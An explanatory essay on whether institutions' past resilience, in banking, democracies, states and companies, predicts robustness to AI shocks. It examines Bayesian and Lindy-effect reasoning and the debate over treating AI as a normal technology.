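# Does past institutional resilience predict robustness to new AI shocks?

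## What a record of survival is and what is inferred from it

Institutional resilience is the ability of lasting organisations and systems of rules, such as courts, banks, states and health services, to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. People who expect societies to cope with artificial intelligence (AI) often argue that these institutions have survived wars, crashes, pandemics and earlier technologies, so they will probably survive AI too. In banking, the argument is that the system has survived several crises, so it will survive one that AI causes.

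Central bankers supply the first half. The governor of the Bank of Finland, Rehn (2026), in *Systemic risk, resilience and competitiveness in a changing technological landscape*, credits the reforms after the global financial crisis with making European banks far more resilient, and adds that recent shocks tested them severely while the system stayed broadly stable. The Bank of England, in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), likewise judges that the UK's banking system has been resilient. Neither goes on to the second half. Rehn warns about AI-powered cyberattacks, and the Bank of England thinks AI is making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat. Anyone who does want to get from the record to the prediction needs four premises:

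1. The system really did survive its earlier crises.
2. Its own qualities explain why.
3. It still has those qualities.
4. An AI-driven crisis would test the same qualities.

A record of survival can reflect real defences and still fail to predict robustness to new AI shocks. In the speech *Strengthening operational resilience for the age of AI*, Frank Elderson (2026), a member of the Executive Board of the European Central Bank (ECB), observes that no cyberattack has yet threatened the viability of a major bank. He says this is "not a coincidence", because years of work by banks and their supervisors made successful attacks costlier and many attackers moved on to easier targets. But he expects new AI models to cut the cost of finding and exploiting weaknesses, possibly by orders of magnitude. This could leave banks less protected even if their defences have not weakened, because part of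 their protection came from the cost of attacking them, which also depends on the attackers' tools.

### What the words mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* treats institutions mainly as organisations, or systems of organisations, that have a central role in a society and usually outlast a generation. Lasting systems of rules, such as a constitution, also count here. The entry separates an institution's structure (its roles, tasks and rules) from its function, and most problems with records of survival arise from the difference between the two. A shock is an event or rapid change that could stop an institution from performing its function. It can last an afternoon, as a bank run can, or several years.

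Robustness is the ability to keep working during a shock. Resilience is broader, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. At a 2021 seminar, the economist Markus Brunnermeier compared robustness to an oak that stands up to the wind and resilience to a reed that sways and comes back (Leibniz Institute for Financial Research SAFE, *Facing crises flexibly instead of withstanding them*).

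Researchers don't use these terms consistently, though. The ecologist Levin (2018), in *Resilience and Robustness in Ecological Systems*, notes that some use "resilience" only for recovery and treat robustness as the broader term, while others do the reverse. *How ‘resilience’ became global finance’s mirage of strength*, an essay from the Indian economic research institute NCAER, criticizes the ambiguity for letting policymakers pick whichever meaning suits them. The difference matters in practice. If a payment network goes down for two days and comes back with better backups, it was resilient but not robust, and someone who needed to pay wages on the first day would care mostly that it wasn't robust.

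### Surviving in name and surviving in function

Levin also points out that people must specify which feature of a system they want to preserve before they can say whether the system is robust. For example, a forest can remain recognisably the same forest while species come and go. The point applies well beyond ecology.

An observer who judges an institution's survival by the wrong feature can miss its loss of power, as the Roman Senate shows. Under the Republic, the Senate controlled public money, directed the magistrates in war and decided who would govern each province. Augustus, the first emperor, kept the Senate. But the Roman historian Tacitus, in *Tacitus on the Transition from Augustus to Tiberius*, writes that Augustus gradually absorbed the functions of the Senate, the officials and even the law, while in the calm capital "the titles of officials remained the same." The Senate even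 gained formal powers, since its decrees acquired the full force of law and it tried criminal cases, but senators needed the emperor's approval to stand for office, and those who disliked one of his bills usually stayed away. According to Tacitus, Augustus's successor Tiberius let the consuls take the initiative "as though the Republic still existed".

If survival means keeping the same name, the Roman Senate lasted about 1,350 years, from the traditional founding of Rome in 753 BC to the western Senate's last recorded public act in AD 603. But it stopped directing the Roman state when Augustus took power, or earlier, and nearly half of those years came after he did. An accurate list of the wars and invasions the Senate outlived would not show that it had lost this role.

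Conversely, an organisation can disappear while its function continues. *The evolution of the Bank's approach to resolution* (Ramsden, 2026) describes the arrangements by which British authorities can let banks fail in an orderly way. If those arrangements work, a bank's failure does not show that the banking system is weak. A count of surviving banks could therefore understate the system's strength, just as the Senate's long survival overstates the strength of the Senate.

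Some cases in between are harder to judge. In 2023 a ransomware attack hit the New York branch of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, the largest bank in the world by assets. As Elderson recounts, the bank was financially strong throughout, but the attack disrupted the settlement of trades in US government debt, and the bank reportedly sent a courier across Manhattan with a USB stick to meet its obligations. The bank came through financially, but it did less well on operational resilience, which the Basel Committee, the international standard-setter for bank supervision, defines as "the ability of a bank to deliver critical operations through disruption".

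### Who gets the credit

Even if the function survived, that alone does not establish that the institution's robustness was the reason. Bailey (2026), in *The world today*, speaking as governor of the Bank of England, says that the financial system has become more robust "and so" has absorbed the large shocks of recent years well. That may well be true, because banks changed a great deal after the financial crisis. But in March 2020 the market for US government debt nearly collapsed, and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, stepped in to keep it trading. Brunnermeier cited this at the SAFE seminar as resilience at work. Paul Tucker of the Harvard Kennedy School agreed that central banks are part of a resilient system, but asked whether private markets could have been strong enough to need less help.

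If the system includes the central bank and the treasury, then the rescue was part of the system's own resilience, and the record stands. Whether that record predicts future survival then depends on whether they can carry out another rescue. The Bank of England notes that government debt is rising around the world relative to national income, which leaves governments with less capacity to respond to future shocks. An accurate record can therefore go out of date even if the banks do nothing wrong.

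### What one survived shock is worth

People who argue from records use several kinds of number, often without naming them. A base rate is the share of comparable past cases in which an outcome occurred. If 40 out of 50 hypothetical banking systems kept working through a severe crisis, the base rate of survival is 80%. That is a reasonable first guess at another system's chance of surviving a similar crisis if we know nothing else about it.

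A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that something fails, given that it has lasted until now. An institution with a constant hazard rate of 2% a year has about an 82% chance of lasting another ten years, whether it is ten years old or five hundred. Its age matters only if the hazard rate changes with age, or if the rate is unknown and the institution's age helps to estimate it.

Neither number separates strong institutions from lucky ones. Doing that requires a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Suppose an observer thinks a banking system is equally likely to be robust or fragile, and the system then survives a crisis. If a robust system would survive such a crisis 95 times in 100, and a fragile one 60 times in 100 because many crises pass before they reach the weak spot, the likelihood ratio is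 95 divided by 60, or about 1.6. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, multiplies the earlier odds by this ratio. Odds of 1 to 1 become 1.6 to 1, and the probability that the system is robust rises from 50% to 61%.

| The crisis it survived | Robust system survives | Fragile system survives | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it is robust, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 61% |
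| Harsh | 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 90% |
| Any, with a certain rescue | 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% |

Each row has the same record of survival, but that record ranges from strong evidence of robustness to no evidence at all. A record is evidence of robustness only to the extent that a robust institution was more likely than a fragile one to produce it.

In the row where rescue is certain, the observer has learned nothing about whether the system is robust, but can still predict that it will survive the next crisis, as long as the rescuer intervenes. People who cite a good record tend to confuse predicting survival with inferring strength.

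Two difficulties remain even with a high ratio. First, the figure for fragile systems is unknown in practice, and estimating it requires studying the ones that collapsed, which have often left worse records. Second, "robust" in the table means robust to that kind of crisis. A 90% probability that a banking system can bear heavy loan losses does not imply the same probability that it can keep its computers running.

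### What an AI shock could be

This last point matters because "an AI-driven crisis" could mean several quite different things, and the banks' record bears on them unequally.

One kind of AI shock is misuse, above all cyberattack. Elderson singles out tools like Anthropic's AI model Mythos, which can find and exploit vulnerabilities much faster than earlier tools, combine minor weaknesses into serious attacks, and work backwards from a software patch to the flaw it repairs. A bank can have plenty of capital and still be unable to operate, so the capital banks built up after the last financial crisis offers little protection. The pace of AI progress is also a problem. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, says in *Agents of change* that the length of software task AI models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four in 2024. She admits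 that advances in the spring of 2026 surprised central bankers, and tells them to expect more surprises.

AI can also flood an institution with submissions. In a case Elderson describes, criminals used AI-generated identities to create thousands of fake customers and took out loans in their names, costing the bank millions. Courts, tax offices and benefit agencies also take in applications, and most of them developed when a plausible application took someone time to write. If writing one no longer takes time, an office could fail without anyone attacking its computers.

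Rapid job losses would affect banks differently, through unpaid loans, which bank capital is meant to absorb. Rehn says that, by many estimates, around a fifth of Finland's workforce is in occupations where AI may replace tasks instead of complementing them, and that the possible consequences include unemployment, lost income and higher credit risk. The record of past recessions looks much more relevant to this kind of shock than to a cyberattack, although it may be a poor guide to how many people would lose work at once, or for how long.

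Handing decisions to AI systems may not look like a shock while it is happening. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports from ECB research that banks and asset managers increasingly use AI for credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management, and that firms using it for different tasks can still share a risk if they depend on the same few suppliers. The Bank of England says recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. This kind of change, for which the Senate is a precedent, may leave an institution without the qualities that got it through earlier crises, since the people who made the decisions then may no longer be making them.

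The range of AI shocks extends beyond banking. Bengio and colleagues include AI-enabled biological and chemical attacks, and find little concrete evidence so far on how well most resilience-building measures work against AI risks.

### Five positions

Some people hold that long survival is evidence of strength, often citing the Lindy effect, the tendency of some things to have a longer expected future the longer they have lasted. Others expect institutions to absorb AI as they absorbed earlier technologies, by adjusting their rules and habits. Critics reply that the record is misleading because of survivorship bias, the error of treating survivors as typical of everything that faced the danger. One can also accept the record and still think that AI removes what earlier survival depended on, such as the high cost of an attack. Some argue that success against past shocks can leave an institution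 "robust, yet fragile" (a phrase Levin takes from Jean Carlson and John Doyle) when that success builds resilience to known kinds of shock (specified resilience) while weakening resilience to unforeseen kinds (general resilience).

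## The view that long survival is evidence of strength

Surviving many crises can be much better evidence of strength than surviving one. Suppose one kind of institution fails in 1% of shocks and another kind in 10%. Both will probably survive any given shock, so one survival favours the stronger kind by a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. But the stronger kind has an 82% chance of surviving 20 shocks in a row and the weaker kind only 12%, so the ratio rises to almost 7. People who treat long survival as evidence of strength rely on evidence accumulating in this way.

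### Laplace's rule of succession

In 1814, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun was to fail to rise the next day, given that it had risen every day so far. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord 2023) explains his method with an urn that holds black and white balls in unknown proportions. Someone draws n balls at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, and all of them are white. The method estimates the probability that the next ball will be black. For an institution, each draw stands for a shock and a black ball for failure.

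Let p be the chance that a shock makes the institution fail. Nobody knows p, so Laplace's method treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start. For any particular p, the chance of surviving n shocks is (1 − p)^n. Averaging this over all values of p gives

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1)

By the same calculation, the chance of surviving n + 1 shocks is 1/(n + 2). Dividing this by 1/(n + 1), the chance of surviving n shocks, gives the chance that an institution that has survived n shocks will survive the next, which is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance that it will fail is therefore 1/(n + 2).

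After 20 survived shocks, the estimated risk of failing in the next one is 1/22, or about 4.5%. Dividing zero failures by 20 shocks would give a risk of zero, which nobody should believe. But the risk accumulates over repeated shocks, and the chance of surviving 20 more is 21/41, only slightly better than even.

The rule also starts pessimistically, giving an institution with no record a 50% chance of failing at its first shock. That seems far too high for, say, the courts of a rich democracy. An observer who starts from a 10% risk, as if the courts had already survived eight shocks, would lower the estimate to 1/30, or 3.3%, after they survive 20 more. The starting point matters less as the record grows. Deciding what to count is a harder problem, because the rule treats a mild recession and a world war alike as one draw from the urn.

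### From counting shocks to counting years

Shocks are hard to count, so people often use age instead. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named the Lindy effect after an anecdote about predicting comedians' careers, set in a delicatessen called Lindy's. The writer Nassim Taleb later popularized it with the example that a book that has been in print for forty years can be expected to stay in print for another forty. Ord points out that the term has no agreed definition. In the broad sense, expected future life grows with age. In the narrow sense, it equals the present age. Writers who use the narrow sense disagree about whether they mean the average future life or the median, which is the number of further years that something has an even chance of lasting.

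Ord uses a survival function, S(t), which is the probability that something lasts beyond age t, and a hazard function, λ(t), which is its hazard rate at that age. S(t) equals e raised to minus the total hazard accumulated up to age t, so survival falls faster when the hazard is higher.

Take an institution with a constant hazard rate, k, that the observer knows. Its survival function is S(t) = e^(−kt). Once it has reached age t, its chance of lasting another x years is

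e^(−k(t + x)) / e^(−kt) = e^(−kx)

and t has dropped out, just as an old radioactive atom is no likelier to decay than a new one. There is no Lindy effect, because the observer already knew everything that survival could reveal.

Now suppose that the hazard rate is still constant but the observer doesn't know it, and considers every value between 0 and some maximum K equally likely. The chance of lasting to age t is the average of e^(−kt) over all those values:

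S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt)

When Kt is large, this is very close to 1/(Kt), which halves each time the age doubles. So an institution that has lasted 100 years has an even chance of lasting another 100, and one that has lasted 500 has an even chance of lasting another 500. This is the median version of the narrow Lindy effect. The observer's estimate of the hazard rate should fall roughly as 1/t, even though the institution's real hazard rate is constant. Ord's Bayesian explanation is that an institution with a high hazard rate would probably have failed by now, so each further year of survival makes high rates less credible.

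For the effect to last, the observer must think that the true rate could be arbitrarily close to zero. If they are certain that it exceeds some minimum, the effect fades, because survival can make higher rates seem less likely but can't push the estimate below that minimum. Once the institution is almost certainly at the minimum, its hazard is in effect known and constant. The figures in this table are invented, and each row starts with an average hazard rate of 5% a year.

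| What the observer knows at the start | Estimated hazard at age 50 | At age 100 | At age 500 | Median further life at age 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is exactly 5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 14 years |
| It is somewhere from 0 to 10% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 500 years |
| It is somewhere from 2% to 8% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 2.2% | 32 years |

The same 500 years of survival therefore support predictions of 14, 32 or 500 more years, depending on what the observer believed beforehand. I expect most disagreements about old institutions are partly about which row applies, though people seldom put them that way.

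### Strong all along, or getting stronger

Taleb attributes the Lindy effect to "aging in reverse," in which things he calls antifragile gain strength from stress. An institution might do this by learning from each crisis. Ord accepts that this can happen but shows that the Lindy effect doesn't require it. The longer a sample of a radioactive isotope with an unknown half-life goes without decaying, the longer an observer should expect it to last, because the observer's estimate of the half-life rises even though the isotope itself stays the same.

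In a mixed population, the same pattern appears when the weaker members fail first. In another mechanism, which Ord takes from Taleb, a thing's robustness drifts up and down at random, and the thing fails if its robustness falls to a certain level. Something that has lasted a long time has probably drifted well away from that level, so its prospects are good, but its survival is not what made them good.

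An institution's estimated remaining lifetime can lengthen even while the institution is getting weaker. Ord considers hazard rates that rise as a power of age, such as its square, when the observer doesn't know the scale. The Lindy effect still holds, because the observer's growing confidence that the institution is one of the sturdier ones outweighs the steady increase in its risk. The effect disappears if the hazard rate rises exponentially, as it does in human old age.

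If an institution was strong all along, its long survival is a reason to expect it to last, but not a reason to think the next crisis will strengthen it. Claims that institutions have become more robust, like Bailey's about banks since the financial crisis, need evidence of what changed inside them. Survival alone isn't enough, because an institution that had become stronger and one that had always been strong would have much the same record.

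### Gott's Copernican argument

Ord's main derivation requires a starting belief about hazard rates. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule that appears to require only an age. He applies to time the Copernican principle from astronomy, which is that observers should not assume they occupy a special place. If nothing is special about the moment when someone observes a thing, they are equally likely to be at any point in its total life. There is then an even chance that they are in the first half, in which case the thing will last at least as long again as it already has. More generally, the chance that its remaining life is at least Y times its present age is 1/(1 + Y).

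Gott had the idea on a visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the Wall was eight years old. By his rule, the Wall had an even chance of standing for between 2.66 and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later. At the 95% confidence that Gott prefers, how much longer something will last is between 1/39 and 39 times its present age. A supreme court that has sat for 200 years would have between about 5 and 7,800 years left, a range that would be hard to plan around.

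The rule has nevertheless done well in tests. Gott applied it to the 44 Broadway plays running on the day his paper appeared in 1993. Ord reports that 42 had closed by 2016, all within the rule's 95% intervals, and that about 94% of the 313 world leaders in power in 1993 had left office within theirs.

The physicist Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that such tests are irrelevant to Gott's predictions. In a large group of things picked without regard to age, about half will indeed be in the first half of their lives, but Gott makes predictions about particular things whose ages he knows. Caves shows that once an observer knows the age, the Copernican principle adds nothing. The observer should start with their existing beliefs about the thing's total lifespan, rule out the spans shorter than its present age, and rescale the remaining probabilities so that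 they add up to one. The prediction then depends entirely on the beliefs they started with.

In 1999 Caves tried to settle the matter with a bet. He collected the ages of 24 pet dogs from people in his department and picked the six that were over ten. Gott's rule gave each an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each dog that it wouldn't, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott declined, saying that the rule applied only to a dog chosen at random from the whole sample. By 2008 all six dogs had died, and none had reached twice its 1999 age.

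Gott's prediction does follow from one starting belief, that the probability of a total lifespan T falls in proportion to 1/T². This belief suits things with no identifiable time scale, and Caves thinks Gott's rule is the best available for them. But human institutions usually have time scales. A baseball team's fortunes depend on players' careers and changes of owner, and a government's depend on elections. Caves adds that observing how something is doing now is usually more informative than refining one's beliefs about its lifespan. For a bank, that would mean giving more weight to its accounts and computer systems than to its founding date.

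Ord partly reconciles the two sides by separating calibration from accuracy. If someone guessed every year that each person would live as many years again as they had lived so far, half the guesses would be too low and half too high, so the method is well calibrated. But it is inaccurate, because the guesses are far too low for children and far too high for the old. The Lindy guess is as accurate as possible only when lifespans follow the right power law, which has to be checked against data for institutions.

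### Whether real institutions show the effect

Companies have the best records. In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) studied more than 25,000 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales in a financial database, and as dead when it stopped. Many were still reporting sales when the period ended, so the team used survival analysis, which keeps these companies in the sample and counts one that has survived 30 years so far as having lasted at least 30 years.

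The hazard rate was roughly constant. Half the companies disappeared within about ten years (estimates range from 7 to 12, depending on the method), and a company that had lasted for decades was about as likely to disappear in the next ten years as a younger one. If some companies had been much sturdier than others and stayed that way, the risk of disappearing should have fallen with age among the survivors. Companies that started out larger did tend to last longer, but such differences were either too small to show in the overall pattern or cancelled out by some effect of ageing.

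However, only about 8% of the deaths were bankruptcies or liquidations, while 45% were mergers and acquisitions, after which a company often continues as part of another. Daepp and colleagues therefore measured how long companies stay listed under their own names more than how well they withstand shocks.

They also found more very old companies than a constant hazard rate would produce. At 10% a year, about 4,500 out of 100 million companies should reach 100 years and none should reach 200, yet several in Japan and Europe have lasted hundreds of years. A small group with very low hazard rates would explain this, and a Lindy effect might exist within that group. But even very old companies can fail. The Japanese company Kongo Gumi, founded in AD 578 and arguably the oldest in the world, went into liquidation in 2006.

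The evidence for democracies is more encouraging, at least for one kind of threat. In *The hunt for stable democracy* (2014), the political scientist Svolik counts 90 democratic breakdowns between 1789 and 2008. Military coups caused 55 of them. In another 27, which Svolik calls executive takeovers, elected leaders dismantled democracy themselves, usually by abolishing or manipulating elections. In the underlying article, *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2014), Svolik treats consolidation as a quality that can't be observed directly and infers it from a large and lasting fall in the risk of breakdown at some point in a democracy's life.

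Such a fall occurs after about two decades, when a democracy's annual risk of a coup drops from 1 in 33 to 1 in 200. At the higher rate, it has about a 54% chance of getting through 20 years without a coup, and at the lower rate about 90%. Svolik found no comparable fall in the risk of executive takeovers, which remain a danger however old the democracy is. A long democratic record is therefore good evidence that a country will avoid a coup, but much poorer evidence that it will withstand a president who gradually weakens the legislature, roughly as Augustus did with the Roman Senate.

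Svolik's results complicate arguments like that of Treisman (2021), who estimates from historical data that the hazard of democratic breakdown in the United States is extremely low, far below that in any democracy that has failed. The estimate may be right, but to the extent that it relies on the age of American democracy, Svolik's results would support it for coups but not for takeovers.

Premodern states seem to have done the reverse of what the Lindy effect predicts. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off. On these figures, a state that had lasted 150 years was in more danger than one that had lasted 50. An ending could be anything from a change of ruling elite to the loss of government and writing. Their own database holds 324 states, and they saw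 a similar pattern in 291 political units from the Seshat database, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024). The risk rose more slowly than a person's risk of dying, which doubles every six or seven years (Washington State University, *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, 2023). Scheffer and colleagues suggest environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and extractive institutions as possible causes.

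It is also possible that young states were never especially safe. Wand (2024) proposes in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis* that many states that collapsed early are missing from the databases. They left little for archaeologists to find, and historians may classify a short-lived state, such as the eleven-year English Commonwealth, as a revolt. Researchers also sampled most of the Seshat data at 100-year intervals, so a brief state could fall between two dates and be missed.

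Wand modelled states as having a constant risk of ending and a chance of being recorded that starts at zero and rises with age. This model fitted the 324 states almost exactly as well as the model with rising risk. Their scores on the Akaike information criterion, a standard measure for comparing models, differed by about 1.1, which is negligible. The rising-risk model fitted the Seshat data somewhat better. Wand doesn't claim to have refuted Scheffer and colleagues, but the result makes the evidence for an early rise in risk look much weaker.

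Ciliberti (2025) concludes in *On the Life Cycle of Empires* that long survival does not make an empire more stable, perhaps because its rivals keep adapting too. The lifetimes of 168 empires, which averaged 298 years, fit the exponential curve that a constant risk of collapse would produce. Samuel Arbesman's earlier study of 41 ancient empires found the same shape. Some of the list's choices are debatable, such as counting Rome and Byzantium as one empire but each Chinese dynasty separately, and a good fit to 168 cases can't rule out a modest change in risk with age.

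These findings don't establish a general law. As democracies age, their risk of coups falls, but their risk of takeovers apparently does not. For listed companies, risk hardly changes with age. Researchers disagree about premodern states, but neither side finds that age made them safer. A believer in the Lindy effect could fairly reply that all these studies measure age, while the argument from a record of survival is about shocks. A state that spent 200 quiet years behind mountains has survived fewer shocks than one that fought off six invasions in 50 years. I think this is a good reply, but it means giving up the claim that age alone is evidence of strength and taking on the harder task of listing the shocks and how severe they were.

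A constant risk can still be reassuring if it is low. A democracy with a 1 in 200 annual risk of a coup is fairly safe from one next year, whether or not that risk falls further. In that case, the evidence of safety is mainly the rate of coups in similar democracies, and the length of its own record adds little.

### The same urn

All of these calculations assume that future hazards come from the same source as past ones. Laplace's rule applies to the next shock only if the same process produces it as produced the earlier ones. Ord's hazard rate can be unknown, but it must stay constant or change smoothly according to a formula. Gott's argument requires the present to be an ordinary moment in the institution's life. Ord warns that predictions of very long lifespans can be especially fragile when a new phenomenon missing from the model could cut those lifespans short.

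Some AI shocks, such as a wave of unpaid loans after job losses, may come from the same urn as past shocks. For a shock from a new urn, the 20 earlier survivals don't count, and Laplace's rule again gives a survival probability of 1/2, which reflects ignorance more than danger. If an observer were also certain that AI had added a lasting risk of failure of at least 0.5% a year, the institution's median remaining life could not exceed about 139 years, even if it had already lasted a thousand.

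## The view that institutions will absorb AI as they absorbed earlier technologies

Whether past institutional resilience predicts robustness to AI shocks depends partly on how closely AI resembles earlier technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that the resemblance is close. They call AI "normal" because they think it is a tool people can keep under control, and that its effects on society will take decades to arrive, as those of electricity did. They also call electricity and the internet "normal", so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They openly assume that AI is similar enough to past technologies for the same patterns to apply, unless specific evidence shows otherwise.

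Fisher and Severini (2025) think that much of the debate about AI's future depends on assumptions of this kind. They say people who disagree about whether AI will transform society disagree mainly about the history and future of technological change, and less about the technologies themselves.

Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument about the economy on how slowly organisations took up earlier inventions. They make a separate argument about misuse, based on how defenders caught up with attackers. AI could break either pattern without breaking the other.

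### Slow adoption and the economy

Narayanan and Kapoor split technological change into stages. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. People and firms then adopt the products, and their use gradually spreads through society (diffusion). A leap in invention does not necessarily speed up the later stages, because organisations still have to change how they work, retrain staff and satisfy regulators.

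The main example is electricity, which barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also required new ways of hiring, training and organising workers.

Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero, an AI system that learned chess by playing against itself, needed only hours of practice, while self-driving cars needed more than two decades because safety limited how much they could practice at each stage. Hospitals also have reasons for caution. A tool for predicting sepsis from Epic, a software company, seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting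 sepsis that doctors had already found.

Even in ordinary office work, many people can use AI but only for a small share of their time. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. An article in Prospect gives the example of radiologists, whom the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton once expected AI to replace. The Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than when Hinton made the prediction. In November 2026, Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, still found the adoption of generative AI so normal as to be boring.

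This is decent evidence that institutions will have time to adjust to economic change, but weaker evidence that they will use the time well. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that regulators were slow to act on social media, where it is hard to prove that a company's product caused a particular harm. They also expect AI to cause serious problems short of catastrophe, such as heavy job losses in some occupations, rising inequality and democratic backsliding. They compare these problems with the exploitation that came with the Industrial Revolution, which society absorbed, though many people who lived through it suffered greatly.

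Slow adoption on average doesn't protect an institution that adopts quickly. New York City released a chatbot, apparently without enough testing, that told businesses to break the law. A court or benefits office that used poorly tested AI in its decisions could do a lot of damage while the rest of the economy was still running pilot projects.

### Why misuse needs a separate argument

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that criminals can use AI without the reorganisation a factory would need. They write that slow diffusion limits the effects on jobs, but that the danger from misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on how much resilience society builds.

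"AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay, uses phishing to argue that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the AI model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether it is for marketing or fraud, so training the model to refuse would either block honest users or fail to stop dishonest ones. But the email still has to get past spam filters, browser warnings, the operating system's protections and the training of whoever opens it. Defenders built these barriers over decades against human attackers, and the barriers work in much the same way when AI writes the email. Similarly, someone planning a biological attack needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials.

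The 2026 essay uses this argument against what it calls extraordinary government intervention. An intervention is more extraordinary the more it restricts activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. Stopping a company from releasing a model because criminals might misuse it could do all three.

Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that such restrictions would work for long. Nuclear non-proliferation was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and they estimate that openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones. They add that governments have restricted the wrong things before. The US government once put export controls on encryption software, tried to require a way for officials to read private messages,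 and criminally investigated a programmer who had released an encryption program. Courts and later administrations undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

### The record of bug-finding tools

The essay's most specific historical evidence is about software that finds security flaws. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs and checks whether it crashes. A symbolic execution engine treats the inputs as unknowns, as in algebra, and works out which values would lead the program into each part of its code. Kapoor and Narayanan say that these tools have been "superhuman" for years, meaning that they find flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone, including criminals, could download them for free.

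Yet these tools became mainly defensive. Cybersecurity defenders paid for much of their development and could use them more effectively than attackers because they had deeper access to the systems being tested. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that language models improve on these tools, but argue that society has already absorbed a much bigger jump, from unaided humans to automated search. They ask why the newer improvement should call for extraordinary measures when the earlier one didn't.

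This is better than a record of survival alone because it identifies a mechanism that could work again. If both sides have the same tool, the side that can inspect and repair its own code has an advantage.

But the tools automated only part of an attack. When a fuzzer makes a program crash, a skilled person usually still has to work out whether the flaw is exploitable and write the code that exploits it. Elderson is concerned that Mythos can do this later work too. If the need for skilled labour kept most flaws from turning into attacks, the history of fuzzers doesn't show what happens when that labour becomes cheap.

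The defenders' advantage also depends on their ability to make repairs. A large software company can test its code and fix it within a day, but a hospital running old software from a supplier that has closed down can do neither. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge the problem and say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk. So the record is strongest for technology companies and weakest for many of the institutions whose survival is in question.

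They also admit that the earlier transition was painful. Early in the internet's history, attackers briefly had a large advantage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Bug bounties (payments to people who report flaws), better browsers and operating systems, automated testing and faster patching eventually brought the problem under control. They think government action could plausibly have reduced the harm in the meantime. In this report's terms, the early internet was resilient but not very robust. A similar period would probably do more damage today because so many payments, medical records and public services now depend on computers.

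Building resilience would require the US government to pass laws, provide money, coordinate agencies and quickly warn thousands of local organisations, and they call its record on such policies "underwhelming". They blame decades of accumulating procedures and opportunities to block decisions. Even where people on both sides of the AI debate agree, such as on transparency and protection for safety researchers, they could point to no concrete federal action when they wrote. This is a serious problem for a forecast that institutions will cope, because the proposed defence relies on the government doing something it has so far done badly.

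### Thompson's objection

Kapoor and Narayanan were replying to Thompson (2026), a journalist who agrees with half of their view. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, he calls their 2025 essay one of the best pieces of writing about AI. He finds it normal for a new technology to inflate a bubble, destroy some jobs while creating others, and cause safety chaos until regulators catch up, as happened in American meatpacking and coal mining. He also thought the economic evidence seemed to fit, since US growth was average and unemployment was under 5% more than three years after ChatGPT appeared.

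Then he asks what happens if they are wrong. Some researchers expect AI systems to build better AI systems, and so on, which no earlier technology did. Cars changed the world, he writes, but they "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses." By Kapoor and Narayanan's account, he thinks AI is abnormal because its capabilities can emerge without even its developers expecting them, and that this justifies rules to keep companies from selling products that are too dangerous. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts much faster change, also rejects the comparison with earlier technologies.

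Their reply is mostly about remedies. They agree that AI poses misuse risks, but argue that restricting releases would delay misuse by a few months at most, and that the restrictions would have to become harsher as models got cheaper to train. A country that relied on restrictions would have little else to fall back on if they failed. Better defences, they argue, would help whenever and wherever an attack came.

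That is a reasonable case against relying on restrictions, but it doesn't answer much of Thompson's objection. AI could be unlike any earlier technology and restrictions could still be a bad response to it. His objection matters for institutions because a defence usually has to target a known threat. Spam filters and DNA screening exist because people knew about fraud and bioweapons. If a new model can do something its own developers didn't anticipate, hospitals and banks probably haven't prepared for it either. A few months' delay could then help a lot. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this, since they say that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

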